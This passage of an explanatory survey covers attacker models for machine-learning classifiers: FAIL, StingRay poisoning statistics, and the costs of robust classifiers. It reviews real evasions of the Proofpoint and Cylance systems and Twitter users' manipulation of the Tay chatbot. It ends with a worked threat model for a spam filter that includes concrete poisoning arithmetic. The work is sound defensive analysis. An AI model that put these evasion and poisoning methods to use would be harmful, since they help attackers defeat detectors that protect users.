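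*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a more recent paper on network intrusion detection, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that real attackers can't see a detector's gradients and that outsiders normally can't test inputs on it. It considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the detector the most practical attack. The paper adds little independent evidence, though, because it uses this argument to support a lightweight alternative to existing defences and bases it partly on the earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues.

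### What if the attacker knows or controls only part of the system?

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, offer a way to describe weaker attackers precisely. Their FAIL model has four parts:

- Features: which of the classifier's features the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: which learning method the attacker uses to prepare the attack, and how close it is to the defender's.
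- Instances: which labeled training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

For example, a spammer might know that a filter uses both words and the sender's reputation, but be able to change only the words. A description of this attacker would list reputation under features but not under leverage.

Suciu and colleagues used the model to test an evasion attack that altered handwritten digits and a poisoning attack called StingRay, which makes a classifier get one chosen input wrong without damaging its other answers. To get a malicious Android app past a malware detector, a StingRay attacker takes benign apps that already resemble it, adds a few of its features to each, and waits for the defender to train on them. The attacker doesn't choose the labels, but when the researchers built more than 19,000 such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service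 that scans files with many antivirus programs, 89% passed as benign.

The table shows how often each attack worked on the defender's classifier if the attacker went ahead with every attempt. The photographs come from CIFAR-10.

| What the attacker lacks | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, photographs | Poisoning, malware detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 74% | 50% |
| Knowledge of some features | 3–7% | 67–74% | 5–13% |
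| The exact learning method or its settings | 10–20% | 68–72% | 42–48% |
| Some training data (30% for images, 90% for malware) | 18% | 76% | 27% |
| Control over some features | 4–80% | 72–79% | 32% |

Keeping features secret protected the malware detector well. An attacker who knew only 20% of the features saw 79% of the attacks succeed against their own copy of the detector, but only 5% would have worked on the real one. But secrecy hardly protected the photograph classifier from poisoning, so a defender can't assume that it will work for every kind of data.

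Knowing the distribution can partly replace knowing the training set. In another test on the malware detector, the attacker had none of the defender's examples but had other apps from the same source. 24% of the attacks would have worked with about 8,500 of these apps, and 39% with about 44,000. A spammer with a large collection of ordinary business mail may be in a similar position.

Limited leverage made a larger difference on two other systems. One predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, using both tweets and public vulnerability databases. The attacker can write tweets but cannot edit the databases, and StingRay succeeded only 6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the system. The other system predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. StingRay succeeded against it 63% of the time in one scenario, but only 5% of the time when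 the attacker could influence few of the features. A defender can therefore make poisoning harder by combining data from sources that no single attacker controls.

These experiments also show that an attacker may need very little data. When the attacker had full knowledge, successful attacks on the malware detector used an average of 77 apps in a training set of about 85,000, or 0.09%. Individual inputs can therefore be vulnerable to a targeted attack even though the large shares of poisoned data assumed in many papers may be unrealistic.

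### When is a more robust classifier worth its cost?

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most companies do not yet need classifiers built to resist attacks. Such classifiers cost more to train and usually make more errors on ordinary inputs. If a company can make attacks unlikely by other means, it may do better to keep the more accurate classifier.

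Their model compares the expected cost of errors. Let A be the ordinary classifier's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, c_n the cost of an ordinary error and c_a the cost of a successful attack. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary classifier, while the robust one gets attacks wrong no more often than other inputs. If the robust classifier is less accurate by z, the two have equal costs when

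z = c_a p A / (c_n(1−p) + c_a p).

If accuracy is 95%, attacks make up 1% of inputs and costs are equal, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust classifier is worthwhile only if its accuracy is above 94.05%, even before counting the extra cost of training.

Accuracy counts a blocked legitimate message the same as a missed spam message, which is a problem for a spam filter. If the extra errors all fell on legitimate mail, a 0.95-point loss of accuracy would raise the false-positive rate by more than nine times a limit of 0.1%, so the filter could be unusable even if it broke even in this calculation.

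Raff and colleagues rate evasion as realistic when the attacker has little or partial knowledge of the classifier, but impractical when the attack requires full knowledge. They rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical in every case. These ratings are the researchers' own judgments about an average company.

Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight published cases. In one, people evaded Proofpoint's spam filter. They read scores and other data that the filter added to emails, trained a copy of it, and used the copy to design messages that passed. Raff and colleagues consider the remaining risk low because the attack did not defeat the rest of the detection system. In another case, people found a list of trusted content inside the antivirus product Cylance and added strings from it to malware, much as spammers add good words. The researchers think a more robust classifier was one of the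 few workable remedies in this case, because anyone could buy the product and study it.

The review contained no poisoning by attackers with little or partial knowledge, partly because Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied only on human effort. One example is the attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to write racist messages. A defender should count such attacks, since the damage does not depend on whether the attacker used an algorithm. NIST also reports mass emails aimed at Gmail's filter, which are hard to reconcile with a poisoning risk of almost zero.

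Some of the proposed alternatives are useful against poisoning. One is to digitally sign each training example together with its label, so that any later change to either can be detected. An attacker can then affect only new examples, and the defender can return to an earlier version of the data. The defender also needs to sign a list of everything in the dataset, because signatures on individual examples would not reveal that one had been deleted.

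### Why assume a stronger attacker?

Underestimating an attacker can do much more harm than overestimating one. In the model by Raff and colleagues, if a successful attack does 10 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the defender can accept losing 8.7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 0.95. If it does 100 times as much harm, an otherwise poor classifier could be worthwhile. They themselves advise governments, banks and companies that supply models to others to take strong attackers seriously. They also expect attacks on classifiers to become more attractive as other weaknesses disappear.

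An attacker's access can grow quickly. Someone may steal a model or buy a product that contains one, and the defender cannot then make the model secret again. A limit on the number of inputs is also easy to change, so Grosse and colleagues warn against relying on current settings in a security assessment.

Attackers can also search automatically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep whichever works best. Gradients make the search more efficient by showing which parts of a file matter most, but an attacker with enough attempts may not need them. Most of the case evidence that attackers rely on simple tricks dates from 2021 and 2022, and cheaper tools could make it outdated.

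However, a defender who assumes a stronger attacker, and so prepares for larger changes to malicious inputs, will flag more legitimate ones. It therefore seems sensible to be pessimistic about what an attacker knows, since a defender can rarely check this, and to base assumptions about volume on measurements and enforced limits where possible.

### A threat model for a spam filter that retrains weekly

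Suppose a company receives 50,000 legitimate emails a week. Every Monday, it retrains its spam filter on 50,000 legitimate messages and 50,000 spam messages from recent months. The attacker is an outsider who wants to get spam through or legitimate mail blocked. The table gives a possible threat model, with the evidence for each assumption.

| Element | Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The legitimate mail that other people send, except replies that the attacker provokes | Good for outsiders, who can't write other people's mail. The forged-sender example from Barreno and colleagues shows why the exception is necessary |
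| Can add | Any message, from many addresses | Strong. Anyone can send email, and attackers have tried this on Gmail's filter |
| Can alter | Only their own messages, and only before sending | Good if the company signs stored examples, as Raff and colleagues suggest |
| Can remove | No stored messages, but up to 0.1% of legitimate examples indirectly, by getting the filter to flag them | An inference from how the filter retrains, which holds only while the filter stays within its false-positive budget |
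| Labels | Attack messages usually count as spam, but some harmless ones count as legitimate | Moderate. This follows Huang and colleagues, with an exception for messages like the watch seller's harmless one |
| Poison fraction | 1% of the training set labeled as spam, plus 0.1% labeled as legitimate | Weak. These are planning figures that the company has to enforce |
| Knowledge | The learning method, the features and a sample of similar mail, but not the stored messages | Moderate. The Proofpoint case shows that outsiders can copy a filter, and Suciu and colleagues show that similar data can be useful |
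| Test inputs | Any wording, with unlimited attempts on a copy of the filter | Moderate. Someone may be able to buy the same product or build a copy |
| False-positive budget | 0.1% of legitimate mail, or 50 messages a week | A policy choice, which depends on what a lost message costs |

The poison fraction is the least certain entry. The company could enforce it by limiting how many training messages come from one sender or one group of similar messages. An attacker with many addresses and varied wording could get around these limits, so the company should also test the filter with a higher fraction, such as 5%.

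The attacker's 1,000 messages labeled as spam make up 2% of the spam examples. If the filter scores words as SpamBayes does, the attacker can turn any word that appears in fewer than 2% of legitimate messages into a sign of spam by putting it in all 1,000. A limit on message length reduces the damage. If the filter learns from at most 500 different words per message, the attacker can put the same 500 words in every attack message, or use 5,000 words and put each in a tenth of the messages. Each of the 5,000 words would then appear in only 0.2% of spam, so it would become a sign of spam only if it were rarer than that in legitimate mail.

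The 100 messages labeled as legitimate allow a different attack. If they all contain an invented word that appears nowhere else, its spam score falls to about 0.005. The attacker can plant many such words and use them the following week to disguise spam. If 1,000 of those spam messages then enter the training set labeled as spam, each word's score rises to about 0.91. With weekly retraining, the disguise therefore works for about a week, provided that someone recognises the spam.

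Whether the assumption about removal holds depends on where the labels come from. If the filter uses its own decisions as labels, any legitimate message it flags enters the next training set as spam. With only 50 such errors a week, this does little harm. But if a dictionary attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, as in the SpamBayes experiment, the attacker would in effect have removed or relabeled a large part of the legitimate data. Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, which pauses retraining when false positives exceed a limit, would help here.

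To check whether the filter stays within its false-positive budget, the company needs legitimate messages that people have verified by hand and that the filter was not trained on. With 10,000 messages, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about ten errors, though chance could easily make it five or fifteen. Twenty or more would be strong evidence that the filter exceeds its budget. The messages should also come from recent mail, or the test will miss errors on new kinds of legitimate messages.
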